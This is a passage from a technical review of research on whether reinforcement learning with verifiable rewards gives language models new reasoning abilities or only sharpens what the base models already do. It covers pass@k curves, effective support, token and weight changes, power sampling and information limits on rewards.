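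For ways of reasoning, the most important assumption Chen and colleagues make is that the training distribution already contains successful responses with reasonable probability. They see little hope of good coverage otherwise. If one in ten documents that pose a certain kind of problem also solves it correctly, a well-fitted model will usually produce a solution within a moderate number of samples. The assumption seems reasonable for mathematics in the style of textbooks and forums. There is no such guarantee for a way of reasoning that appears in no document. The model may still give it a usable probability by recombining things it has learned, but that depends on how networks generalise beyond their data, which can't be determined from a theorem about fitting the data.

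## Does repeated sampling show that the base model already had the answers?

How hard it is for reinforcement learning to find an answer depends on how often the base model already gives it. Researchers can't calculate that frequency for a real model, but they can estimate it by sampling the model repeatedly. Yue and colleagues did this in 2025 for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained by RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve and had taught them no new reasoning. Much research since then has tried to confirm or refute that conclusion.

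### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly compared base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B with trained counterparts from SimpleRLZoo. This open project had applied GRPO directly to the base models and rewarded only correct answers. The models were tested on six sets of problems, from the grade-school word problems of GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. Yue and colleagues also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which other groups had trained to do well on the AIME. The programming comparisons started from models that had already had supervised training, because training with reward alone tends to be unstable for programming. They are therefore a less direct test of what pretraining provides.

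Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues drew between 128 and 1,024 responses per problem. They used a temperature of 0.6, which exaggerates the differences between token probabilities, and a "top-p" rule, which kept only the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the second never appears under this rule, however many samples one draws. Even 1,024 samples therefore don't cover everything a base model could write at a temperature of 1, the setting they used in their own training runs.

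The curves crossed on all the mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about nine points at $k=128$. On the AIME, Oat-Zero and DAPO led their base models by up to nearly 30 points at small $k$, but the base models still overtook them as $k$ grew.

An average doesn't show whether a model gained some problems and lost others, so the lists of solved problems are more informative. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed four that its starting model had solved.

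Yue and colleagues also trained models themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured one GRPO run at several points:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

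They emphasise that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On unseen problems, however, the model gained 14.9 points at $k=1$ and lost only 0.8 at $k=256$ in the first 150 steps. In the next 300 steps, it gained 3.2 and lost 4.4. By the end, it had gone through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and its score on them was still rising fast. Much of the narrowing in this run seems to result from training too long on too few problems.

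Five other algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's. After training with any of the six, the model's single-attempt score on unseen problems was more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern on easier problems. It looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Before that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 samples. On average, 23.5% of its single samples were correct, so most of these problems took only a few samples. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), also argue that base models are better than they look, and get better answers from them by changing only the sampling method.

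Reaching the same answer is weaker evidence than using the same reasoning. To compare the reasoning, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a response $y$ is under a model $m$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_m(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_m(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that each token was, on average, about as predictable as a coin toss. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the least surprising of the base model's own responses, so they look like text that the base model would often write. However, the test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a single unusual step barely changes it. If a 1,000-token solution is ordinary except for one token with a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity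 by just 1.4%. The test would therefore miss a new procedure that consists of one unexpected move followed by routine work.

Distillation had a different effect from RLVR. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy that DeepSeek had trained on R1's long chains of thought, and the copy scored well above the base model at every number of samples. A 7B model could evidently learn abilities that RLVR had not given it. But much of R1's own reasoning came from reinforcement learning on a far larger model. The comparison therefore shows that reinforcement learning didn't produce this reasoning when it started from the 7B model, but it doesn't settle whether it could when starting from a better one.

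### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average, so at $k=1{,}024$ it would solve about 64% of the problems, or 19 out of 30, as many as the trained 7B model solved. Language models don't guess uniformly, but lucky guesses can clearly inflate scores at the large values of $k$ that the argument depends on.

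Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the base model's success. They had the 7B base model answer the AIME problems without any intermediate reasoning and removed those it occasionally guessed. The curves showed a similar trend on the 18 problems that remained. The researchers then read the successful chains of thought on the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

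Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) thought these checks were too few. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. There were too many chains of thought to check by hand, so they used an 8B model from DeepSeek to check each one several times. They reported the results under lenient, majority and strict voting rules.

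They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which was trained from it. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. By CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to $k=1{,}024$. The 2025 result is more reliable because the competition took place after the base model's training data cut-off. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

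If the judge was right, correct reasoning on some AIME problems was too rare for the base model to produce even in 1,000 attempts. But the judge may have been biased towards the trained model's style. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model's responses on the 2024 AIME average about 1,250 tokens and DAPO's about 6,900. Wen and colleagues require a chain to be complete as well as accurate, so a terse solution that skips steps can fail even if its idea is sound. Skipped steps also caused the only unclear case in the hand check by Yue and colleagues. Wen and colleagues did inspect many of the base model's chains and found real errors, so style probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

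They also give a theoretical reason why a reward for answers should improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct reasoning},\qquad -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for incorrect reasoning}$$

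With $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.1$ and $p_c=0.2$, the expected advantages of correct and incorrect reasoning are about +1.46 and −0.36. Training favours correct reasoning as long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, even though the checker tests only the answer. This applies the within-group comparison that Abdulsalam and colleagues described to one feature. The theorem explains how correct reasoning becomes more common, but it is compatible with sharpening because the model has to sample some correct reasoning first.

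### From zero probability to effective support

Wu and colleagues tried to turn the limit into a theorem. Write $q$ for the base model and let the support of a model be the set of correct responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Then, for training on the model's own samples,

$$\operatorname{supp}\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}q(\cdot\mid x)$$

Training can't reward a response that the model never samples, so as $k$ grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k can't end up above the base model's.

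For an actual language model, this excludes nothing. No response has a probability of exactly zero, so both pass@k curves eventually reach 100%. Training could raise a solution from a probability of $10^{-300}$ to near certainty without violating the theorem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small threshold $\varepsilon$, for instance one in 10,000:

$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(q)=\{y\ \text{correct}:\;q(y\mid x)>\varepsilon\}$$

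This is the effective support. Responses can enter it during training, which they call expansion, or drop out of it, which they call shrinkage.

A second theorem covers this version. It limits how much probability an update can give to a response outside the effective support, provided that the model's KL divergence from the base model is at most $\delta$. The limit is always at least $\sqrt{2\delta}$ or 1, whichever is smaller, so it rules out nothing once $\delta$ reaches 0.5. Raising the success rate on the AIME puzzle from 4% to near certainty takes a divergence of about 3.2, so the theorem constrains only training that has barely changed the model's behaviour on a hard problem.

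Effective support is still the right notion because a training run draws a limited number of samples. In the run that Yue and colleagues tracked, each of the 2,000 problems got about 230 rollouts over 450 steps. A solution whose probability stayed at one in 10,000 would have had about a 2% chance of appearing at all. So the base model's pass@256 on a training problem is a fair estimate of whether that run could find a correct answer to it, unless practice on other problems made a correct answer more likely.

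A single success may also be too few for RL to teach a model a new action. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied a setting in which the researchers knew both what a model's prior favoured and what the evidence supported. A model learned a new action only after enough groups of attempts had included a success using it. The researchers could calculate the required number of groups before training, and it held across learning rates, variants of GRPO and model sizes. The threshold $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on the training budget as well as the base model, so a company that can run 1,000 times as many rollouts has a larger effective support.

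### Longer training and larger models

A run of 450 steps is short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and exploration may need more time. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that earlier studies had stopped before exploration could produce results and had concentrated on mathematics, on which base models had already been heavily trained. They trained a 1.5B model for a long time, using a KL penalty, regular resets of the reference model and other measures to keep its responses varied. They reported clear gains at large $k$ on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles.

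Wu and colleagues compared the ProRL model with its starting point, a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They drew 8,192 samples for each mathematics problem and 2,048 for most others. In their first count, the trained model gained 3 mathematics problems and lost 59, and on the remaining benchmarks it gained 23 and lost 76. A revised version of the paper added more programming problems and more models:

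| Trained model | Parameters | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| AceReason | 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1 | 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, including the one for prolonged training. But most problems stayed solvable, and many of the changes may be small. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700, at the usual 95% confidence level, so a problem can count as gained or lost even if its success rate hardly changed. The AIME problems are nearly useless at this scale unless the reasoning is also checked, because random guessing would find the right answer to almost all of them in 8,192 tries.

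The puzzle results depend heavily on the chosen $k$. In one task, which is to colour a network of 20 points so that no two connected points share a colour, the starting model solved almost none of the puzzles on the first attempt, 13% within 32 attempts and 90% within 4,096. The ProRL model solved 88% on the first attempt. Its gain therefore counts as a large expansion at $k=32$ but as almost entirely sharpening at $k=4{,}096$. On another task, Boxnet, the ProRL model was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, with 49% against 35%. On a third, which involves computing powers of numbers, the starting model solved everything within 32 attempts, while the ProRL model never got past 90%.

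Some apparent gains on Reasoning Gym came from answer formatting. The starting model often wrote fractions or lists in a form that the checker rejected, while ProRL's training had included these puzzles and taught the expected form. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and accepted more answer formats. Their first version listed dice puzzles among the expansions, but in the revised figures the starting model solves all of them within 8,192 attempts.

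*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages. Early training exploits what already works and may narrow the range of solvable problems, and prolonged training then widens it through exploration. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) suggests nearly the opposite order. It tracked individual problems and found that some with no success in 256 attempts became solvable, but that losses increasingly offset these gains as training continued. Some of the gains may be luck, because a problem with a constant success rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved in the next 256. The run by Yue and colleagues fits the overtraining account better, since most of its losses came late. Training longer on the same problems evidently doesn't fix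 the narrowing, though training longer on new and varied problems might.

None of these comparisons involves a model above 32B parameters, which is small by current standards, and there are hints that size matters. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models called Guru on several kinds of task. On the AIME, the curves for the base and trained models crossed at 7B but never at 32B. In the table above, the 14B models lost the fewest problems, although they also got fewer samples. But DAPO-32B is as large as the bigger Guru model, and its base model did overtake it on the AIME, so size alone can't explain the results. These experiments also give little basis for predicting what happens in much larger models.

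### Lost variety or lost ability?

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and a second in 2%, and training changes these rates to 99% and 0.01%. The average score rises from 26% to about 50% at $k=1$ but falls from nearly 100% to 51% at $k=256$, so the curves cross. This doesn't establish that the model has lost the ability to solve the second problem. It may produce its most common wrong answer more consistently, while a slight change in prompt or sampling would bring the solution back.

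To test whether lost randomness explains the trained model's lower pass@k, Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its tokens were as unpredictable as the base model's (from 0.6 to 0.9 on one benchmark). Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the loss of randomness explains only part of the gap. The test doesn't prove that the ability is gone, because a higher temperature makes every token more random and doesn't specifically restore the approaches that training made rare.

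Token-level randomness is a poor measure of how varied a model's answers are. Wu and colleagues found that the ProRL model's individual tokens were less predictable than its starting model's, but its final answers varied less. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the spread of answers fell from the equivalent of 3.7 equally common answers per problem to 1.9. Part of this drop is due to higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often gives fewer different answers.

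The revised version of *The Invisible Leash* also shows that the ideal solution of the reward objective with a KL penalty never lowers the success rate on any problem, since it multiplies the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor of at least one. With independent samples, pass@k therefore can't fall at any $k$. The narrowing seen in the crossing curves must come from real training falling short of this ideal, for example because it has few samples per problem and because an update for one problem also changes the responses to others.

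If so, better training should reduce the damage, and there is some evidence that it does. When Yue and colleagues used 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8, pass@128 rose, although the base model still scored higher given enough attempts. Adding a weak KL penalty towards the base model, which might be expected to help, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) changed the training objective. It first trained models to succeed at least once in $k$ attempts and then switched to ordinary training, which improved their single-attempt scores on puzzles and on questions about images.

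### Reward before supervised training

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked whether sharpening comes from reward at all. They pretrained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, a large share of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. From each copy they trained one model by reward alone, one on worked solutions alone, and one first on worked solutions and then by reward.

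After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32. When supervised training came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning by itself expands what a model can do, and that supervised training restricts exploration. They suspect a model that has already seen solutions to the training questions has little left to discover.

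The experiment does show that the order of training matters, but "expansion" is too strong a word for gains at $k=32$. Ordinary sharpening can produce such gains. If it raises a problem's success rate from 1% to 30%, pass@32 rises from 28% to nearly 100%. The curves in the study by Yue and colleagues often crossed only at larger values of $k$. They crossed for the study's mathematics models even though those models, too, had no separate supervised stage. Alibaba's pretraining data for Qwen2.5 may have contained enough worked solutions to have the same effect as a supervised stage, but outsiders can't check.

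Other results from the same experiment suggest that pretraining matters. On the harder MATH problems, reward alone did less well than supervised training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining made the gains from reward much larger. Quadrupling the model's size did not, and using more rollouts did not change the final result. Copies with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher one afterwards. When Bansal and colleagues supplied about 23 different solutions per problem, supervised training alone beat reward at $k=8$ and $k=32$, so a varied set of outside solutions gave the model more coverage than its own exploration did. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sensibly concludes that one can't describe what reinforcement learning does without describing the model it started from.

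### What a crossing curve can prove

Much of the disagreement comes from compressing a model's success rates into one number. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes reporting $\mathrm{Cover}(\tau)$, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least $\tau$ per attempt. Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve:

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 \mathrm{Cover}(\tau)\,k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

All values of $\tau$ count equally at $k=1$, but at $k=1{,}024$ more than 99.99% of the weight falls on success rates below 1%. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts then scores almost the same as one that solves it every time.

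When the answers are hard to guess and there are enough problems, a crossing shows that the base model sometimes solves problems on which the trained model has become worse, and that a higher pass@1 doesn't prove new abilities. A crossing doesn't show that training added nothing, because gains on some problems can coexist with larger losses on others. Curves that don't cross prove little, since the experimenters may have stopped sampling too soon. Wen and colleagues cite a lasting advantage that AceReason's developers reported on a set of recent programming problems, in tests that went up to $k=1{,}024$. But when Wu and colleagues drew 2,048 samples for the 7B version, its starting model solved 84 of the 131 problems and the trained one solved 83. Sometimes the trained model solves problems that the starting model never solves within the sampling budget. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*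 (2025) gives a maze example in which a model that had failed in up to 512 attempts reached a success rate of about 10% after training.

Since pass@k doesn't record how a model reached its answers, a crossing is only weak evidence about whether the style of cognition has changed.

The curves also understate what sharpening can do for long tasks. Suppose a task needs three steps and the base model completes each of them once in 1,000 attempts. It then completes the whole task once in a billion. If training raises the success rate of each step to one in two, the model completes the whole task one time in eight. Tests of the separate steps at large $k$ would show no new ability, even though the model now often completes a task that it almost never completed before.

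## How much of the model does reinforcement learning change?

Counting solved problems measures the effect of training only indirectly. Researchers can also compare the base and trained models directly, using their next-token choices, their weights (the network's parameters) and the distance between their output distributions. By most of these measures, reinforcement learning changes surprisingly little, and many researchers infer that it adds no new ability. The evidence that the changes are small is stronger than the evidence for that inference.

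### Changed tokens

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of base and trained Qwen models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model wrote each solution, always choosing its most likely token. At every position, the researchers checked which token the trained model ranked first after the same text. The two models' top choices differed at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was on average between second and third in the base model's ranking, and the base model was far less certain than usual about the next token.

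Their abstract says that the promoted token always comes from the base model's top five, but their table shows exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. At the higher rate, a 1,000-token solution contains about one such token, which is too many to ignore if a single unexpected token can start a new procedure.

The base model then wrote the answers, with the trained model's top choice swapped in wherever the two disagreed. The score matched the trained model's exactly, as it must if both models always take their most likely token, because the swaps then reproduce the trained model's answer word for word. In the more informative control, random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens gave no improvement.

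In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its average score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then sampled tokens from the base model as usual, except where the two models' top choices differed. There they used the trained model's top choice instead. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

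In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team made such exchanges in both directions between Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it, SimpleRL and the stronger DAPO. The table gives the average number of tokens per response that the team had to swap to recover or erase the gain.

| Trained model and test | Trained model's tokens put into base responses | Resulting score | Base tokens put into trained model's responses | Resulting score |
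|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 | 8% → over 25% | 29 | 26% → about 8% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 | 8% → over 44% | 173 | 45% → about 8% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 | 5% → over 14% | 31 | 13% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 | 5% → over 33% | 181 | 32% → under 4.5% |

The team also compared the base and trained models' token probabilities on text that the trained models had written. The distributions were nearly identical at over 98% of positions for SimpleRL, but at only over 83% for DAPO. Where they differed, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. DAPO also changed some tokens that the base model had predicted with high confidence. So the idea that reinforcement learning only selects among tokens the base model already found likely fits SimpleRL, the weaker model, better than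 it fits DAPO. Supervised training on the same base model changed far more positions than DAPO did.

### Changed weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of public models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, while supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Several of the methods they count as reinforcement learning use fixed sets of preferred responses instead of new responses generated by the model during training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on newly generated responses, and 86% of its weights were unchanged.

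Many weights appear unchanged because of rounding. Developers usually store weights in a compact number format, bfloat16, in which a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026). Using a test suited to this format, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, the two versions of ProRL, which had unusually long training, had the fewest unchanged weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) repeated their training in a more precise format, and the models performed identically but their updates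 were no longer sparse. Reinforcement learning evidently makes very small changes to most weights, and rounding hides many of them.

Researchers disagree about where the visible changes are. Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly over the layers, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the middle layers. Pretraining does affect which weights reinforcement learning changes. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they checked, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. This shared pattern disappeared when they rotated the weights in a way that preserved what the network computed. But nobody can yet infer a way of reasoning from the locations of the changed weights.

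The whole change may also fit in relatively few parameters. Akgül and colleagues added a small set of parameters to each base model and trained only those to imitate the model trained with reinforcement learning on 100 problems. The additions were 0.27% to 0.49% of the model's size, and the results matched the accuracy of the models trained with reinforcement learning on two benchmarks. For a 7B model, however, even 0.27% is 19 million parameters, which is easily enough to encode a new skill.

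### Distance travelled

KL divergence measures how much a model's behavior changes, regardless of which weights changed. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of versions on the same prompts, some with supervised examples and others with GRPO without a KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their old abilities. The researchers compared four training methods on the science task, and the methods that used the model's own samples also kept it much closer to the base model by this measure.

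They found that this distance predicted forgetting well, with $R^2=0.96$ in a small image-classification experiment and 0.71 for the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller distances for GRPO than for supervised training, but the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52. The evidence that reinforcement learning stays closer to its starting point is therefore stronger than the evidence that distance determines forgetting.

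The reason lies in the data. A method that only imitated the model's own correct responses also stayed close, so penalising wrong responses isn't essential. For a simplified setting, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the policy gradient leads to the closest distribution with perfect reward. If the network can represent it, that distribution is the base model restricted to its correct responses. When the base model succeeds with probability $p$, the trained model's KL divergence from it is then

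$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

This is 13.8 for a success rate of one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, 20.7 averages about 0.02 per token, so training could turn a one-in-a-billion success into a certainty and still appear to have barely changed the model. Supervised training can change the model more without teaching it more, because it also copies the wording and style of its examples.

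### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, it should be possible to sharpen the model directly and skip the training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this by raising the probability of each whole response to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=4$, the value they used, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no rewards or known answers.

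Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose the response "ab" has a probability of 40%, "ba" and "bb" have 25% each, and responses starting with other tokens share the rest. The first token is then more likely to be "b" than "a", by 50% to 40%. With $\alpha=2$, a lower temperature squares these probabilities and favours "b" even more, by 0.25 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses favours "a" instead, by 0.16 to $0.0625+0.0625=0.125$. The power distribution therefore gives less weight to likely openings that have no strong continuation.

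Nobody can compute the sum over all responses, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The base model first writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. The program then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It accepts the new text $y'$ in place of the old text $y$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y'\mid x)^\alpha\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y\mid x)^\alpha\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\}$$

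where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ as a rewrite of $y$. Including $q$ corrects for the fact that the model proposes some texts more readily than others. After ten attempted rewrites the model adds another block, and the process repeats up to 3,072 tokens. On MATH-500, this generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

| Model, accuracy on MATH-500 | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
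|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain, and lowering the temperature alone achieved more than half. The Phi result is less impressive than it looks because GRPO had hardly improved that model. If power sampling matches GRPO's score, the base model's probabilities already contain enough information to reach that score, so GRPO's improvement over the base model isn't evidence of new knowledge. The two methods may still solve different problems or reason in different ways.

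The match also fails on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three other model pairs, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 and gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. Part of the difference on MATH-500 arises because they sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline already included some of the benefit of sharpening. On the AIME, the sampler had trouble with long responses, and 22% of them had no final answer, compared with 12% under ordinary sampling. The sharpened distribution may lack the right solutions, or ten rewrites per block may be too few to reach that distribution. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster sampler for the same distribution that did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 comparisons, but none of them used the AIME.

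*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) reports that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model mainly at a small number of highly uncertain points, which occur in clusters. Reinforcement learning also makes many of its changes at such points. But sharpening makes likely responses more likely whether they are right or wrong, while a reward adds information about which responses are right.

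### The information in a pass or a fail

Information theory puts a limit on how much. If a rollout succeeds with probability $p$, its pass/fail reward carries on average at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p=0.5$ this is 1 bit. At $p=0.001$ it is about 0.0114 bits, so the model needs some 88 rollouts to receive one bit. A rare success is worth about 10 bits when it comes, but 999 of every 1,000 rollouts are failures that reveal almost nothing.

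A supervised example carries $-\log_2 p(y\mid x)$ bits relative to what the model already expects. If the tokens of a 1,000-token solution have a typical probability of one half, the solution carries 1,000 bits, about as much information as the rewards from 88,000 rollouts at a success rate of $p=0.001$. However, most of the solution's bits concern phrasing, while the reward concerns only correctness. The rewards from all 5.3 million rollouts in the R1-Zero run could have supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

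A method that Akgül and colleagues call ReasonMaxxer needs far less feedback. It samples 20 responses to each of 150 problems, keeps 50 problems that have both right and wrong answers, and trains the model only at positions where it is highly uncertain. Grading the responses provides at most 3,000 bits of feedback, not counting the feedback used to choose settings. Qwen2.5-7B's average over six benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%, while two conventionally trained versions scored 41.0% and 48.5%. Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, but their method still weights the model's own attempts by their advantages, so it resembles a short round of reinforcement learning on attempts collected in advance. The result does show that a few thousand bits can be enough when the base model is already close.

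Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards carry zero bits of information about correctness. Clay and colleagues found that training with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts can improve a model that already gives the right answers high probability. The improvement can't come from anything the model learned about mathematics from the rewards. The researchers' explanation is that the model samples its most probable answers most often, so those answers are also rewarded most often. On a broad mix of prompts, random rewards made the output more random and damaged the model's abilities.

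The limit applies to how much information rewards provide, not to what a model can do with that information. For example, 38 bits are enough to specify the correct choices at 38 forks with two equally likely branches each, but a model that guessed at every fork would get them all right about once in 275 billion attempts.

### Eliciting a capability or creating one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines this difference using a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling and training. This is close to the effective support discussed earlier. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creates one if it brings new behaviours into the set. Both supervised learning and reinforcement learning can elicit or create capabilities,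 depending on where the candidate responses come from.

They borrow a picture from physics, where a system trades low energy against disorder. Here, high reward plays the part of low energy, and the KL penalty keeps the distribution broad. In the ideal solution with penalty strength $\beta$, a rare behaviour $a$ becomes more common than a familiar behaviour $b$ when

$$\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}>\ln\frac{p(b)}{p(a)}$$

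If $b$ starts out 1,000 times as common as $a$ and $a$ earns one more unit of reward, $a$ overtakes $b$ once $\beta$ falls below about 0.145. An apparently sudden discovery can therefore be the elicitation of something the model already did, but rarely.

In Li and Liu's picture, some behaviours lie behind a barrier, where the model must take several unlikely steps in a row. For these behaviours, small changes at each token can amount to creating a new ability. Suppose a solution depends on 38 decisions and the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.3. It would solve the problem about once in $7\times10^{19}$ attempts. If training made every decision reliable, a token-level comparison would still show only 38 modest changes, each promoting an option the base model already ranked highly. The 38 swaps in the Qwen team's experiment can't all have been this important, because the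 base model solved 8% of the AIME problems without any. But the example shows that a small share of changed tokens doesn't establish that an ability was already within reach.

Clay and colleagues argue that rewards for partial progress can teach behaviours that the base model has a negligible chance of producing. For their film quotation, the reward was based on the number of edits separating the model's output from the target. Teaching such a behaviour would count as creation under Li and Liu's definition, although the reward here already contains the target.

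Accessible support, like effective support, depends on the budget, and Li and Liu say it has no single correct estimate. The distinction is therefore useful for comparing training runs but a poor basis for judging reinforcement learning in general.

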